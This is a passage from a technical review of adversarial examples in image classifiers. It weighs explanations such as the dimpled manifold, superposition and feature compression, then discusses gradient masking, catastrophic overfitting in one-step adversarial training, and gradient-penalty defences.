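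This limits the claim but does not refute it. Li and colleagues extracted the features from networks trained on labels, so it is unsurprising that the features work best for such networks, which were also the subject of the original claim. But if the information were a property of the images alone, other methods should have found more of it.

### The dimpled manifold

Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel (2021), in *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*, start by observing that photographs lie near a surface, or manifold, with far fewer dimensions than the space of all pixel values. They propose that the first few passes through the training data bring the decision boundary close alongside this surface, and that further training slowly pushes shallow dents into the boundary so that each image ends up on the correct side. In this model, an attacker only has to move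 an image away from the surface by the depth of a dent, so the change is tiny and doesn't resemble any class.

The model also gives a geometric interpretation of the relabeling experiment. Suppose cat images lie just above the boundary and guacamole images just below it. The attack moves each cat image below the boundary and labels it "guacamole", and moves each guacamole image above the boundary and labels it "cat". A network trained on the altered images must again put "cat" above and "guacamole" below, so its boundary ends up close to the first network's, and it classifies the original images correctly.

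Shamir and colleagues saw both phases when they trained a small network on points in a plane inside a three-dimensional cube. On CIFAR-10, the average distance from test images to the boundary fell in the first few epochs and then fluctuated, although it was already small before training.

For real images, they estimated the surface with an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image to k numbers and reconstructs it. Varying the k numbers gives k directions along the surface. They then restricted PGD to those directions and measured how much longer the change had to be.

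| Dataset | k | Length along the surface, relative to unrestricted PGD | Expected by chance, √(d/k) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 16 | 3.6 | 7.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 128 | 6.2 | 4.9 |
| ImageNet | 3,584 | 5.7 | 6.5 |

Changes along the surface looked meaningful, such as shortening an aeroplane's wings to turn it into a bird, while perpendicular changes looked like noise and were only 1% to 3% longer than unrestricted ones.

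The last column weakens this evidence considerably. It gives the ratio expected for a classifier that is linear over these distances and whose gradient points in a random direction. Only about √(k/d) of that gradient's length lies along the surface, so an attacker confined to the surface has to go √(d/k) times as far as an unconfined one. The measured ratio exceeds that value only on CIFAR-10. Shamir and colleagues found the same pattern in angles, with adversarial changes more perpendicular to the surface than random vectors on CIFAR-10 but less perpendicular than random vectors on MNIST and ImageNet.

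The estimated surface is also inaccurate at the scale of adversarial perturbations. Reconstructed images differed from the originals by an average Euclidean distance of 7.9 on CIFAR-10 and 38.8 on ImageNet, while the unrestricted attacks needed changes of only about 0.3 and 0.15. The directions are therefore taken at a point much further from the image than the adversarial example is. Shamir and colleagues also leave open why adversarial examples transfer between networks.

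All of this is compatible with local linearity. Their method assumes that the classifier is almost linear close to each image, and the dents describe how the boundary bends from one image to the next. The model resembles a curved version of boundary tilting. Melamed's later theorem about untrained weights gives another explanation for large gradients perpendicular to the data that does not involve dents.

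### Superposition

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, look for the cause of adversarial examples in how networks store information. Researchers who study the inner workings of networks often treat a layer's activity as a sum of features, each with its own direction. A layer with n units has only n perpendicular directions, but if few features are active at once, it can store many more than n of them in directions that overlap slightly, an arrangement called superposition.

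The overlaps normally do little harm, but an attacker can make their effects add up. Suppose 80 features each overlap a target feature by 0.1. Activating each of them by 0.05 adds 80 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.4 to the target. This is the same kind of sum as in the linear explanation, with hidden features in place of pixels. Superposition may therefore explain some of the sensitivity that a linear attack exploits.

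The account is partly nonlinear, because networks can learn negative biases that keep a ReLU unit off until the interference passes a threshold. Below the threshold, the gradient does not reflect the interference, so a single gradient step might not exploit it.

Gorton and Lewis tested the idea on toy networks that compress 100 features into 20 hidden units and then reconstruct them. Making the features rarer in the training data increases superposition. Across 30 networks, vulnerability to a one-step ℓ2 attack rose with superposition, apart from a dip where the networks stored features in opposite pairs. Adversarial training reduced superposition. In one example, the average overlap between features was about twice as large in the normally trained network as in the adversarially trained one.

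The evidence from real networks is weaker, because nobody can directly change superposition in them. Gorton and Lewis trained sparse autoencoders, which approximate a layer's activity using a few features at a time, on ImageNet ResNet-18 networks with different amounts of adversarial training. The reconstructions were more accurate for more robust networks. They take this as a sign of less superposition and say they know of no other explanation. Another possible explanation is that robust networks discard fine detail, which would make their activity easier to describe even if their features overlapped just as much.

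PGD examples activated 2.8 times as many of these features in the last stage of the network as unaltered images did, which fits the idea that attacks work by activating many interfering features. FGSM examples activated only 1.02 times as many. Since FGSM also fools ordinary ImageNet networks on many images, an attack probably doesn't need a large increase in active features to succeed.

Superposition can't be necessary for adversarial examples either. Softmax regression has no hidden layer that could represent features in superposition, yet FGSM made it misclassify almost every MNIST digit.

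### Feature compression

*Feature compression is the root cause of adversarial fragility* (Gao, Lu and colleagues, 2024; ICLR 2026) compares networks with the best possible classifier for the same data. It proves that a network can be only 1/√d as robust as that classifier, where d is the number of input values, or about 1/388 as robust for an ImageNet-sized input. The paper builds on *An Information-Theoretic Explanation for the Adversarial Fragility of AI Classifiers* (2019), which attributes fragility to classifiers reducing hundreds of input values to a few outputs.

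One of the theorems uses images x = Az, where z is a list of d entries, each +1 or −1, and A is a fixed d by d matrix of random Gaussian numbers. The label is the last entry of z.

- With high probability, any two images from different classes are at least a constant times √d apart. A classifier that picks the nearest possible image can therefore withstand changes of that order.
- A linear network that outputs the label exactly must ignore all the other entries of z. It can only respond to the one direction perpendicular to the first d − 1 columns of A.
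- The last column of A has length about √d, but its component in that direction has length of only about 1. A change of that order flips the label.

The network uses only a small, "compressed" part of the feature that separates the classes. Gao and colleagues argue that this part belongs to a robust feature, rather than being a non-robust feature in the data, and that removing it from the images would be a mistake.

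The gap depends heavily on the data being discrete. If the first d − 1 entries of z could take any value, moving an image a distance of about 2 in the network's direction could turn it into a genuine image of the other class. The two classes would then be close together, and the optimal classifier would be as fragile as the network. The optimal classifier in the theorem also needs access to all 2^d possible images. For photographs, labeling by the nearest stored image in pixel space would be much less accurate than using a neural network.

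Gao and colleagues reject the linear explanation because every classifier, even an optimal one, tolerates much larger random changes than adversarial ones. But their main theorems concern linear networks, and their theorem for nonlinear networks assumes that the linear prediction has a small error. Like Tanay and Griffin, they show that fragility depends on the direction of the weights, which adds a condition to the linear explanation rather than replacing it.

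For trained networks, the theory predicts the smallest successful change from the angle between the gradient and the straight line to the nearest image of another class. For linear networks with d = 12, it predicted an average robustness of 0.328 of the optimum, and the measured average was 0.365. Four photographs of English springers were also compared with the most similar photographs of Afghan hounds, using the ImageNet network Inception-ResNet-v2.

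| Pair | Predicted share of optimal robustness | Measured share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.077 | 0.072 |
| 2 | 0.035 | 0.083 |
| 3 | 0.039 | 0.061 |
| 4 | 0.081 | 0.068 |

Gao and colleagues say that theory and experiment match remarkably well, but only two of these four predictions are close. The measured changes were also almost the same length for every image, 5.80 to 5.87, which suggests that the length depended more on the attack's settings than on the images. The title of the group's shorter version, *Feature Compression May Be the Root Cause of Adversarial Fragility* (2026), fits the evidence better.

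### Exponential misalignment

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, consider all the images that a network confidently assigns to a class, not just the neighbourhood of one photograph. They call this set the class's perceptual manifold and, for CIFAR-10, define it as every x with p(class | x) > 0.9. They claim that each class's manifold extends in so many directions that every image is close to it.

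To sample the set, they start from random noise and follow the gradient until the network's confidence passes 0.9. They then compute the variances λ_j of the samples along their principal directions and summarise them with the participation ratio,

(Σ_j λ_j)² / Σ_j λ_j².

This measure equals d if the samples vary equally in all d directions, and 1 if they vary in only one. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network it was about 3,060 out of 3,072, compared with about 10 for real photographs of one class. For an ImageNet ResNet-50 it was over 130,000 out of 150,528, compared with about 20. The image encoder CLIP gave similarly large values, even for a caption made of random letters.

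Salvatore and colleagues then found that, among 18 CIFAR-10 networks, the more robust ones had lower participation ratios, down to about 250. Random noise was also further from the sets with lower ratios. In one network with 71% robust accuracy, the sets with the lowest ratios had values between 80 and 140, and some samples from them looked like horses, dogs and deer.

The first comparison is less informative than it looks. The set of images with p > 0.9 contains a small ball around each of its points, so strictly speaking it has all 3,072 dimensions for every network, robust or not. The set of images a person would call a cat also has all 3,072 dimensions, because a cat stays recognisable when faint noise is added in any direction. The figure of 10 describes only how a collection of photographs varies, and that collection does not include every image a person would call a cat.

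The samples also retain much of the noise they started from. For N samples of pure noise, the participation ratio is about d/(1 + d/N). With the million samples that Salvatore and colleagues used, this gives 3,063 for CIFAR-10 and about 131,000 for ImageNet, almost exactly the values for the ordinary networks. So the measurement mainly shows that a tiny change to noise is enough to make such a network confident. This is adversarial fragility measured around noise, which makes a correlation with robust accuracy much less surprising.

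The recognisable samples are more interesting because the measure does not guarantee them. But one network with 43% robust accuracy still had participation ratios between 1,397 and 3,016 and produced only noise-like samples. A network can therefore become substantially more robust while its sets remain very large.

Salvatore and colleagues support their geometric argument with a toy model in which the set is a randomly placed ellipsoid. As the ellipsoid's dimension rises from near zero to 3,072, the average squared distance from a random image to the ellipsoid falls from about 500 to about 50. That is still a distance of about 7, roughly four times the longest change that the standard CIFAR-10 budget allows.

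They also argue that the linear explanation can't account for PGD's advantage over FGSM. That advantage shows that gradients change within the budget, but we would expect a linear network to have a large perceptual manifold. With two classes, that manifold is everything beyond a flat boundary, and it extends in every direction.

### Tests that could separate the accounts

If non-robust features in the data cause adversarial examples, removing those features should produce a robust network without adversarial training. Ilyas and colleagues tested this by rebuilding each CIFAR-10 training image from an unrelated one, keeping only what an adversarially trained network responds to. Under an ℓ2 budget of 0.25, a network trained normally on the rebuilt images had 48% robust accuracy, compared with 4% for one trained normally on the original images and 82% for one trained adversarially. Robust accuracy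 was 62% when the test images were also rebuilt, so part of the shortfall arises because the rebuilt images differ from real ones.

This is good evidence that the data matter, but Li and colleagues found only limited robustness when they attacked such networks with AutoAttack in the ℓ∞ norm. They found hardly any in networks trained on the rebuilt images with self-supervised methods. The change of norm may explain some of the difference. Li and colleagues conclude that the vulnerability lies in both the data and the model.

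If superposition causes adversarial examples, by contrast, a network with enough room for all its features should be more robust even on unchanged data. Gorton and Lewis didn't test this directly, even in their toy networks, because they kept the number of hidden units fixed and varied how rare the features were in the data. The theorems about random networks show that adversarial examples exist at infinite width, but they don't settle whether this prediction holds, because a random network has no learned features to store. Barsbey (2026), in *On the Interaction of Compressibility and Adversarial Robustness*, reports that certain kinds of compressible structure make a network more vulnerable, even after adversarial training.

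The dimpled manifold and feature compression explanations both imply that the gradient is nearly perpendicular to meaningful directions, but in high dimensions almost any two directions are nearly perpendicular. In three of Gao and colleagues' four ImageNet pairs, the average cosine between the gradient and the line joining the two photographs had a magnitude between 0.002 and 0.004, and two random directions would typically give about 0.0026. On MNIST the averages were 0.11 to 0.28, well above the 0.036 expected by chance. A useful test would have to show that gradients are closer to perpendicular to meaningful directions than random directions are, and so far only Shamir and colleagues' CIFAR-10 result suggests this.

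The evidence for exponential misalignment does not yet include an experiment that deliberately changes the size of the perceptual manifolds. The 18 networks differ in architecture, training data and training method, but none of their developers set out to shrink these manifolds. If someone did so without adversarial training and the network became robust, that would be much stronger evidence that the manifolds' size causes fragility rather than being another symptom of it.

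## When the gradient misleads the attacker and the defender

A gradient-based attack can fail because an image has no adversarial example within the perturbation budget. It can also fail because of gradient masking, in which adversarial examples exist nearby but the network's gradients don't point to them. Running this attack alone can't distinguish the two cases, but a masked network fails once an attacker finds a better direction.

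A small ripple in the loss is enough to cause masking. The function h(t) = t − 0.02·sin(100t) rises by 0.11 between t = 0 and t = 0.1, but its slope at 0 is −1. An attacker who takes a single step of 0.1 based on that slope moves to t = −0.1 and lowers h by 0.11 instead of raising it. If the attacker starts at a random point between −0.1 and 0.1, the slope there has the right sign about two thirds of the time.

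### Training on FGSM examples

Goodfellow and colleagues proposed FGSM partly as a cheap way to train robust networks. Their training loss gave equal weight to each image and its altered version:

½ L(x) + ½ L(x + ε·sign(∇_x L(x))).

On MNIST, adversarial training cut a maxout network's error rate on FGSM examples from 89.4% to 17.9%. A network trained instead on digits with every pixel randomly shifted up or down by ε still misclassified 86.2% of FGSM examples.

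Networks trained on FGSM examples often fail against attacks that take more steps. *Stable and Efficient Adversarial Training through Local Linearization* (Li and Yu, 2022) reports 78.4% accuracy under FGSM and 0.0% under PGD for a CIFAR-10 network trained this way.

Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, explained why. Training on one-step examples lowers the loss only at the point where the step lands. A network can achieve this by becoming robust, so that no nearby point has a high loss, or by developing a gradient that leads the attacker to a harmless point. The training loss is close to zero in both cases, so training doesn't favor the robust network.

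They found this failure in an Inception v3 network that Kurakin and others had trained on ImageNet with one-step attacks of up to 16 gray levels.

| Measurement | Ordinary Inception v3 | Trained on one-step attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Loss under a one-step attack, as a share of the loss under a many-step attack | 19% | 7% |
| Cosine between the one-step and many-step changes | 0.13 | 0.02 |
| Average length of the input gradient | 0.10 | 0.17 |
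| Error on one-step examples from its own gradient | 69.6% | 26.6% |
| Highest error on one-step examples from another network | 43.8% | 36.3% |

The attack on the adversarially trained network fails because the network's gradient points in a poor direction, not because it is too small. The gradient is larger than the ordinary network's, yet gradients from other networks do more damage. Plots of the loss around individual images showed sharp curvature very close to the image, much like the ripple in h. But the ordinary network was also far from linear at this budget. A one-step attack on it reached only a fifth of the loss that a many-step attack did.

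An attacker can leave the curved area before computing the gradient. Tramèr and colleagues' attack spends part of the budget, α, on a random step and the rest on a gradient step:

x† = x + α·sign(r), then x′ = x† + (ε − α)·sign(∇_x L(x†, y)),

where r is Gaussian noise. According to the review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), this attack fooled adversarially trained Inception networks more often than FGSM did, although its gradient step is shorter. That result suggests masking but doesn't prove it, because Tramèr and colleagues found that the random step also helped against ordinary networks.

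Their remedy was to add examples computed from other, fixed networks to the training data. The network in training can't weaken those examples by changing its own gradient. One of the resulting networks won the first round of a 2017 competition on defences, in which the attackers had no access to the network's gradients.

### Gradients that vanish or do not exist

Gradient masking also occurs when the gradient is too small to compute. With the cross-entropy loss, this happens when the network assigns the correct class a probability close to 1. Defensive distillation, which Papernot and colleagues proposed in 2015, produces such probabilities.

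1. Train a network with its logits divided by a "temperature" T, such as 100, before the softmax.
2. Train a second network to reproduce the first one's probabilities, again dividing the logits by T.
3. Use the second network with T set back to 1.

The softmax now receives logits about 100 times as large as during training. If the largest logit would have exceeded the next by 1, it now exceeds it by 100, and the second class's probability falls to about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴, which 32-bit arithmetic often rounds to zero. The attacker then computes a gradient of zero. But scaling the logits does not move the decision boundary. Carlini and Wagner's attack, which uses differences between logits, succeeded against distilled networks every time.

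Saturated networks fail in a similar way. Nayebi and Ganguli trained networks whose units mostly operate on the flat parts of their activation functions, where derivatives are tiny. Brendel and Bethge showed in 2017 that attacks on these networks had failed because of limited numerical precision but succeeded once the gradient calculation was more stable.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences from the ICLR 2018 conference. They found that seven relied on various forms of gradient masking, and broke six of the seven completely and the other partially.

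- Thermometer encoding replaces each pixel value with a row of zeros and ones, so the output changes in jumps and has no useful derivative. Athalye and colleagues ran the real defence in the forward pass and used a smooth substitute in the backward pass.
- Other defences resize the image or switch off units at random, so that each gradient reflects one random draw. Averaging the gradient over many draws solves this.
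- PixelDefend and Defense-GAN use a generative model to clean the image first, and differentiating through such a long computation can make the gradient vanish or explode. Defense-GAN was the defence that they broke only partially.

Both defences without masked gradients used adversarial training, and one was Mądry and colleagues' PGD training. Athalye and colleagues also listed five warning signs of masking.

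- One-step attacks succeed more often than many-step attacks.
- Black-box attacks succeed more often than white-box attacks.
- An attack with no limit on its size fails on some images.
- Random sampling finds adversarial examples that gradient attacks miss.
- A larger budget doesn't raise the attack's success rate.

Tramèr and colleagues' ImageNet network shows a version of the second sign, since examples from other networks fooled it more often than examples from its own gradient. A network without these signs isn't necessarily robust, because an attack may be weak for other reasons.

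### Catastrophic overfitting

Training on PGD examples avoids most of these problems but is slow. Ten-step PGD takes eleven backward passes per batch of images, ten for the attack and one for the weights, whereas FGSM takes two. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, revived one-step training by adding a random start:

δ = Π( η + α·sign(∇_x L(x + η, y)) ),

where each entry of η is random between −ε and ε, α is 1.25ε, and Π clips the result to the budget. On CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8 gray levels, this produced networks that resisted PGD. Wong and colleagues also identified a failure they called catastrophic overfitting, in which robustness to many-step attacks suddenly collapses during training while robustness to FGSM rises.

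Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, tracked a ResNet-18 through such a collapse. Around epoch 23 of training on plain FGSM, its accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0%, while its accuracy under FGSM rose from 43.5% to 86.7%. They also measured gradient alignment, the average cosine between the gradient at an image and the gradient at a random point within the budget. It fell from 0.95 to 0.05 within an epoch, which means the typical angle between the two gradients grew from about 18 degrees to 87.

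After the collapse, a small FGSM step can be more harmful than a large one. *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli, 2021) found that a new decision boundary appears between the image and its FGSM version. The perturbed image enters the wrong class partway along the step and has left it by the end. *SORA* (Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern in a network trained with perturbations of 8 gray levels. The network's accuracy dropped sharply under FGSM steps of 2 gray levels but was high at 6. The paper calls this epsilon overfitting, because the network has learned to resist steps of particular sizes.

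Accuracy on FGSM-altered images can even exceed accuracy on unaltered images. One likely reason is that FGSM uses the correct label to compute its change, so the change contains information about that label. In *Eliminating Catastrophic Overfitting Via Abnormal Adversarial Examples Regularization*, Lin, Yu and Liu identified training examples whose loss falls after the attack step instead of rising. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) compares the collapse to a backdoor, a hidden pattern that triggers a particular label.

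Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli also produced catastrophic overfitting by training on single DeepFool steps instead of FGSM steps. DeepFool's steps became too short to be harmful, without the new boundary that appears along the step in FGSM training.

### Why a random start helps

Wong and colleagues suggested that the random start helps by making the training examples more varied. FGSM alone moves every pixel by exactly ε, to a corner of the allowed region, while a random start also produces points inside it. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this by training on PGD examples after pushing each one to a corner. Robust accuracy was 50.6%, compared with 50.5% for ordinary PGD training, so the network didn't need examples from inside the region.

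They proposed instead that the random start shortens the perturbation. For some pixels, the random step and the gradient step go in opposite directions and partly cancel. At the recommended step size, the perturbation is on average about as long as an FGSM step of 7 gray levels instead of 8, and the linear prediction is more accurate over a shorter distance. FGSM training with a step of 7 gray levels and no random start reached 45.4% robust accuracy, compared with 45.6% with the random start. Both figures are for networks saved before any collapse.

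But shorter perturbations can't be the whole explanation. Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli kept the random start but removed the clipping, which makes the perturbations longer. With a step of ε, the typical change per pixel would be 1.15ε, more than in plain FGSM. Yet robust accuracy rose from 43.6% to 47.6%, and the largest budget without a collapse rose from 8 gray levels to 11.

The random start also helps only up to a certain perturbation size. In Andriushchenko and Flammarion's experiments, plain FGSM training worked up to 6 gray levels and the random start extended this to 9, but robust accuracy was zero at 10. *Towards Rapid and Robust Adversarial Training with One-Step Attacks* (Schwinn, Raab and Eskofier, 2020) found that the method depended on the step size and the architecture, and often produced networks with masked gradients. On ImageNet at 6 gray levels, the random start seemed to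 reduce robust accuracy, from 20.6% with plain FGSM training to 0.1%, although Andriushchenko and Flammarion didn't repeat that experiment with different random seeds.

### A collapse caused by one filter

Andriushchenko and Flammarion reproduced the collapse in a network small enough to inspect, with one convolutional layer of four 3 × 3 filters followed by ReLUs and a linear layer. During FGSM training on CIFAR-10, one filter turned into a Laplace filter, which responds to differences between a pixel and its neighbours. It detects edges but also amplifies noise.

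On an unaltered image, this filter's output was mostly negative, so most of its ReLUs were off. A little random noise switched nearly half of them on. If all the units have equal weights, the cosine between the gradients before and after the noise is

(units active both times) / √(units active before × units active after).

If 2 units are active before the noise and 50 are active after it, including the original 2, the cosine is 2/√100 = 0.2. When Andriushchenko and Flammarion set the filter to zero, the trained network's gradient alignment recovered from 0.08 to 0.71.

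The same paper shows that alignment is high before one-step training begins. It is 0.85 for a ResNet-18, and provably at least 0.5 for very wide one-layer convolutional networks with random weights. This fits the theorems showing that random networks are nearly linear, and it explains why FGSM training works at first. In deep networks, however, Andriushchenko and Flammarion couldn't find individual filters responsible for the collapse.

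### Penalties that keep the gradient steady

GradAlign, Andriushchenko and Flammarion's remedy, adds a penalty to the FGSM training loss:

λ · E[ 1 − cos( ∇_x L(x, y), ∇_x L(x + η, y) ) ],

where η is random noise within the budget and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The cosine ignores the lengths of the two gradients, so the loss may still be curved as long as the gradient's direction stays the same. That is all FGSM needs.

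The table shows robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 against PGD with 50 steps and 10 restarts, averaged over five runs at the end of training.

| Training method | Budget of 8 gray levels | Budget of 16 gray levels |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| FGSM with random start | 45.1% | 0.0% |
| FGSM with GradAlign | 47.6% | 28.9% |
| Two-step PGD | 48.4% | 9.9% |
| Ten-step PGD | 50.0% | 33.2% |

GradAlign's robustness is not mainly an effect of gradient masking. At 8 gray levels, AutoAttack lowered GradAlign's robust accuracy by 3 points, to 44.5%, and lowered the random-start result by a similar amount, to 42.8%. At 16 gray levels, GradAlign kept 20.6% under AutoAttack.

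The GradAlign penalty made FGSM training about three times as slow, because training has to differentiate a gradient with respect to the weights (double backpropagation). Two-step PGD takes only about 1.5 times as many backward passes as FGSM and was slightly more robust at 8 gray levels, so GradAlign is mainly useful at larger perturbation budgets, where two steps aren't enough.

Li and Yu's method, SEAT, penalises the error of the linear prediction itself:

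λ · | L(x + δ) − L(x) − δ·∇_x L(x) |.

In tests on CIFAR-10, a training epoch took 1.5 minutes with SEAT, 3.3 with GradAlign and 1.3 with plain FGSM. Under PGD, robust accuracy was 49.6% for SEAT and 46.8% for GradAlign, but under AutoAttack the two were almost equal, at 44.3% and 44.1%. Most of SEAT's apparent advantage therefore came from PGD overestimating its robustness more than GradAlign's. A version of SEAT that also stops the training loss from falling too close to zero reached 45.8% under AutoAttack.

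*Efficient local linearity regularization to overcome catastrophic overfitting* (Abad Rocamora et al., 2024) introduces ELLE, a regularisation method that avoids double backpropagation. ELLE picks two random points near the image and a third on the line between them, and penalises the squared difference between the loss at the third point and the value interpolated from the losses at the other two. This difference is zero for a linear loss, and computing it requires no derivatives with respect to the input.

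*Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (Pan, 2026) compares many of these methods on a common benchmark at 8 gray levels. Under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, GradAlign averaged 48.0% accuracy with a standard deviation of 0.6 points between runs, while ELLE averaged 32.5% with a standard deviation of 25 points. This large spread suggests that at least one ELLE run collapsed. On Tiny-ImageNet, a dataset of small photographs, ELLE scored higher than GradAlign, with 18.8% against 17.9%.

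### Predicting and reversing the collapse

Teymourian and colleagues detect a coming collapse with PertAlign, the cosine between the gradient used to make the attack and the gradient at the altered image. The second gradient takes little extra computation, because backpropagation for the weight update only has to continue one layer further, to the input. In one run, PertAlign began to fall about 50 batches before accuracy under FGSM visibly diverged from accuracy under PGD. Gradient alignment warned of the collapse equally early in that run, but it requires computing an extra gradient.

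Their training method, SORA, uses the same two gradients to choose the step size. Suppose the slope of the loss along a step of size α₀ falls to a fraction v of its starting value. If it keeps falling at the same rate, the loss peaks at α₀/(1 − v). For example, a slope that falls to 60% of its starting value over 5 gray levels would reach zero at 12.5 gray levels, and a longer step would overshoot the peak. SORA takes this estimate from earlier batches, caps it at twice the budget, and gives each pixel a random step size between zero and the capped estimate.

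On CIFAR-10, SORA used the maximum step size almost throughout. Adjusting the step size mattered more on PathMNIST, a dataset of tissue images, where SORA kept 35.5% accuracy under AutoAttack and three other one-step methods kept less than 2%. Teymourian and colleagues attribute the collapse partly to a lack of variety in the training attacks, but their PathMNIST results give this limited support. Removing the random variation between pixels lowered SORA's accuracy under PGD only from 45.6% to 45.4%, while removing the step-size estimate lowered it to 17.2%.

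Pan studied the weights of a ResNet-18 trained on plain FGSM. The network's accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 44% to 11% within 100 batches, while its accuracy on unaltered images rose from 73% to 80%. A running average of the recent weights kept 44% to 46% robust accuracy over the same period. When Pan moved in a straight line from the averaged weights to the current ones after the collapse, robust accuracy fell by 69% to 77% of its value, but the training loss changed by at most 7.5%. The loss therefore gives the optimizer almost no signal to undo the damage, which is consistent with Tramèr and colleagues' argument about the two kinds of solution.

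Pan's remedy resets the weights to their average whenever robust accuracy on a small validation set drops by more than 8 points. Combined with penalties on the difference between the logits of original and altered images, it gave 50.5% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, the same as PGD training with averaged weights. Without the resets, two of four runs collapsed. Resetting doesn't work for plain FGSM training, where the average eventually drifts too.

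An attack with several steps can also miss the collapse. In these experiments, robust accuracy measured with three-step PGD, using steps of 2 gray levels, rose to 86% while accuracy under ten-step PGD collapsed.

### Vulnerability without linearity

Goodfellow and colleagues expected that a sufficiently nonlinear network would resist adversarial changes. But FGSM training can produce a strongly nonlinear network that a multi-step attack fools as easily as an ordinary one. Training against a linear attack can therefore remove the linearity that the attack relies on but leave the network vulnerable. So adversarial examples don't require gradients to be nearly constant across the whole perturbation budget, although near-constant gradients do explain why a single large step often finds them.

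The linear explanation could still hold over shorter distances. Small FGSM steps fool the collapsed networks, so the gradient at the image can still point in a harmful direction for the first gray level or two. Training has made that gradient an unreliable guide to the loss at the full distance of 8 gray levels.

One-step training can succeed without steady gradients. *Local Linearity and Double Descent in Catastrophic Overfitting* (2021) reports experiments on a small convolutional network at 16 gray levels, in which high local linearity seemed sufficient to prevent the collapse known as catastrophic overfitting but was not necessary. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) finds that a collapsed network has lost almost all the features that several classes share, though this loss could be a symptom of the collapse rather than its cause.

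One of the PGD-trained networks that Durgule studied also combined low gradient alignment with apparent robustness. At the first step of an attack, the cosine between successive gradients averaged 0.76 in a network trained with a budget of 0.1 of the pixel range and 0.20 in one trained with a budget of 0.2. Under an attack with a budget of 0.2, the second network was 68.2% accurate and the first 8.4%. The comparison is imperfect because Durgule measured the cosines at a budget of 0.1, where the two networks were about equally robust. He also didn't run AutoAttack, so gradient masking could account for some of the second network's apparent robustness.

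## Defences that shrink the input gradient or the Jacobian

Adversarial training is slow because it attacks the network on every batch, and its one-step version can collapse. A defender can instead penalise large derivatives with respect to the input during training, without attacking the network. The two approaches are closely related because adversarial training is, to first order, a penalty on the input gradient.

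### Adversarial training as a gradient penalty

If the loss is linear within the budget, the most damaging change raises it by ε times the dual norm of the input gradient. The min-max objective of Mądry and colleagues then turns into an ordinary minimisation:

min_θ E[ L(x) + ε‖∇_x L(x)‖_* ].

For an ℓ∞ attacker, the dual norm is the ℓ1 norm. The equivalence is reliable for small budgets ε but may fail at 8 gray levels, because the error of the linear prediction grows as ε².

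Adversarially trained networks have small input gradients. *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* compares two public ImageNet models, both Swin-B transformers. The average ℓ1 norm of the input gradient was 3,892 in the ordinary model and 37 in the adversarially trained one. In the adversarially trained model, the norm averaged 11 on images where a ten-step PGD attack failed and 76 on images where it succeeded.

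Many defenders penalise the square of the norm instead. Finlay and Oberman (2019), in *Scaleable Input Gradient Regularization for Adversarial Robustness*, derive this version from an attacker who may move any distance r but pays a cost of r²/(2s). If the loss is linear with gradient g, moving a distance r gains r‖g‖_*, so the best distance is s‖g‖_* and the net gain is s‖g‖_*²/2. If the curvature is at most C, and sC is below 1, the net gain is at most

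s‖g‖_*² / (2(1 − sC)).

Bounded curvature therefore only changes the strength of the penalty, which the defender has to tune anyway.

### Logistic regression, the exact case

Two-class logistic regression needs no approximation. With labels y of +1 and −1, the ordinary loss is softplus(−y(w·x + b)). An attacker who can change each input value by ε can lower y(w·x + b) by exactly ε‖w‖₁, so the worst-case loss is

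softplus(ε‖w‖₁ − y(w·x + b)).

Goodfellow and colleagues derived this result in 2014, but their printed formula, softplus(y(ε‖w‖₁ − w·x − b)), is correct only for y = 1. For y = −1 it subtracts ε‖w‖₁ instead of adding it, so the attack would seem to lower the loss.

"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" also compares adversarial training with ℓ1 weight decay, which adds a multiple of ‖w‖₁ to the loss itself. Suppose w = (3, −1, 0.5) and ε = 0.1, so that ε‖w‖₁ = 0.45. The margin in the table is y(w·x + b).

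| Margin | Ordinary loss | Worst-case loss | Loss plus gradient penalty | Loss plus weight decay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.313 | 0.455 | 0.434 | 0.763 |
| 5 | 0.0067 | 0.0105 | 0.0097 | 0.457 |

The gradient penalty slightly underestimates the worst-case loss because the softplus curves upward. Like the worst-case loss, it approaches zero as the classification margin grows, while weight decay adds 0.45 regardless of the margin. Weight decay overestimates the effect of adversarial perturbations even more in deep networks. Goodfellow and colleagues adversarially trained maxout networks on MNIST with ε = 0.25, but weight decay on the first layer with a coefficient of only 0.0025 left training error above 5%. Smaller coefficients allowed training to succeed but brought no benefit.

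### Double backpropagation

To train with a gradient penalty, the optimiser needs to know how the input gradient changes with the weights. Harris Drucker and Yann LeCun solved this problem in the early 1990s with double backpropagation, which they used to improve accuracy on new data. The first backward pass computes ∇_x L, and the software records the steps of that calculation. A second round of differentiation then follows those steps back to the weights. For the penalty ½‖∇_x L‖₂², the result is

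(∂²L/∂θ∂x) ∇_x L,

a matrix of mixed second derivatives multiplied by the input gradient. The software computes this product without building the matrix.

*Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* counts five passes through the network per batch for training with a gradient penalty, two for ordinary training and eight for adversarial training with three PGD steps. On the same eight GPUs, a batch took 1.85 seconds with the gradient penalty, 0.75 seconds with ordinary training and 2.94 seconds with PGD training.

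In ReLU networks, double backpropagation misses the change in the input gradient that occurs when a weight update switches a unit on or off. This is because the slope of a ReLU is constant on either side of its kink, so its second derivative is zero wherever it exists.

### Which derivatives to shrink

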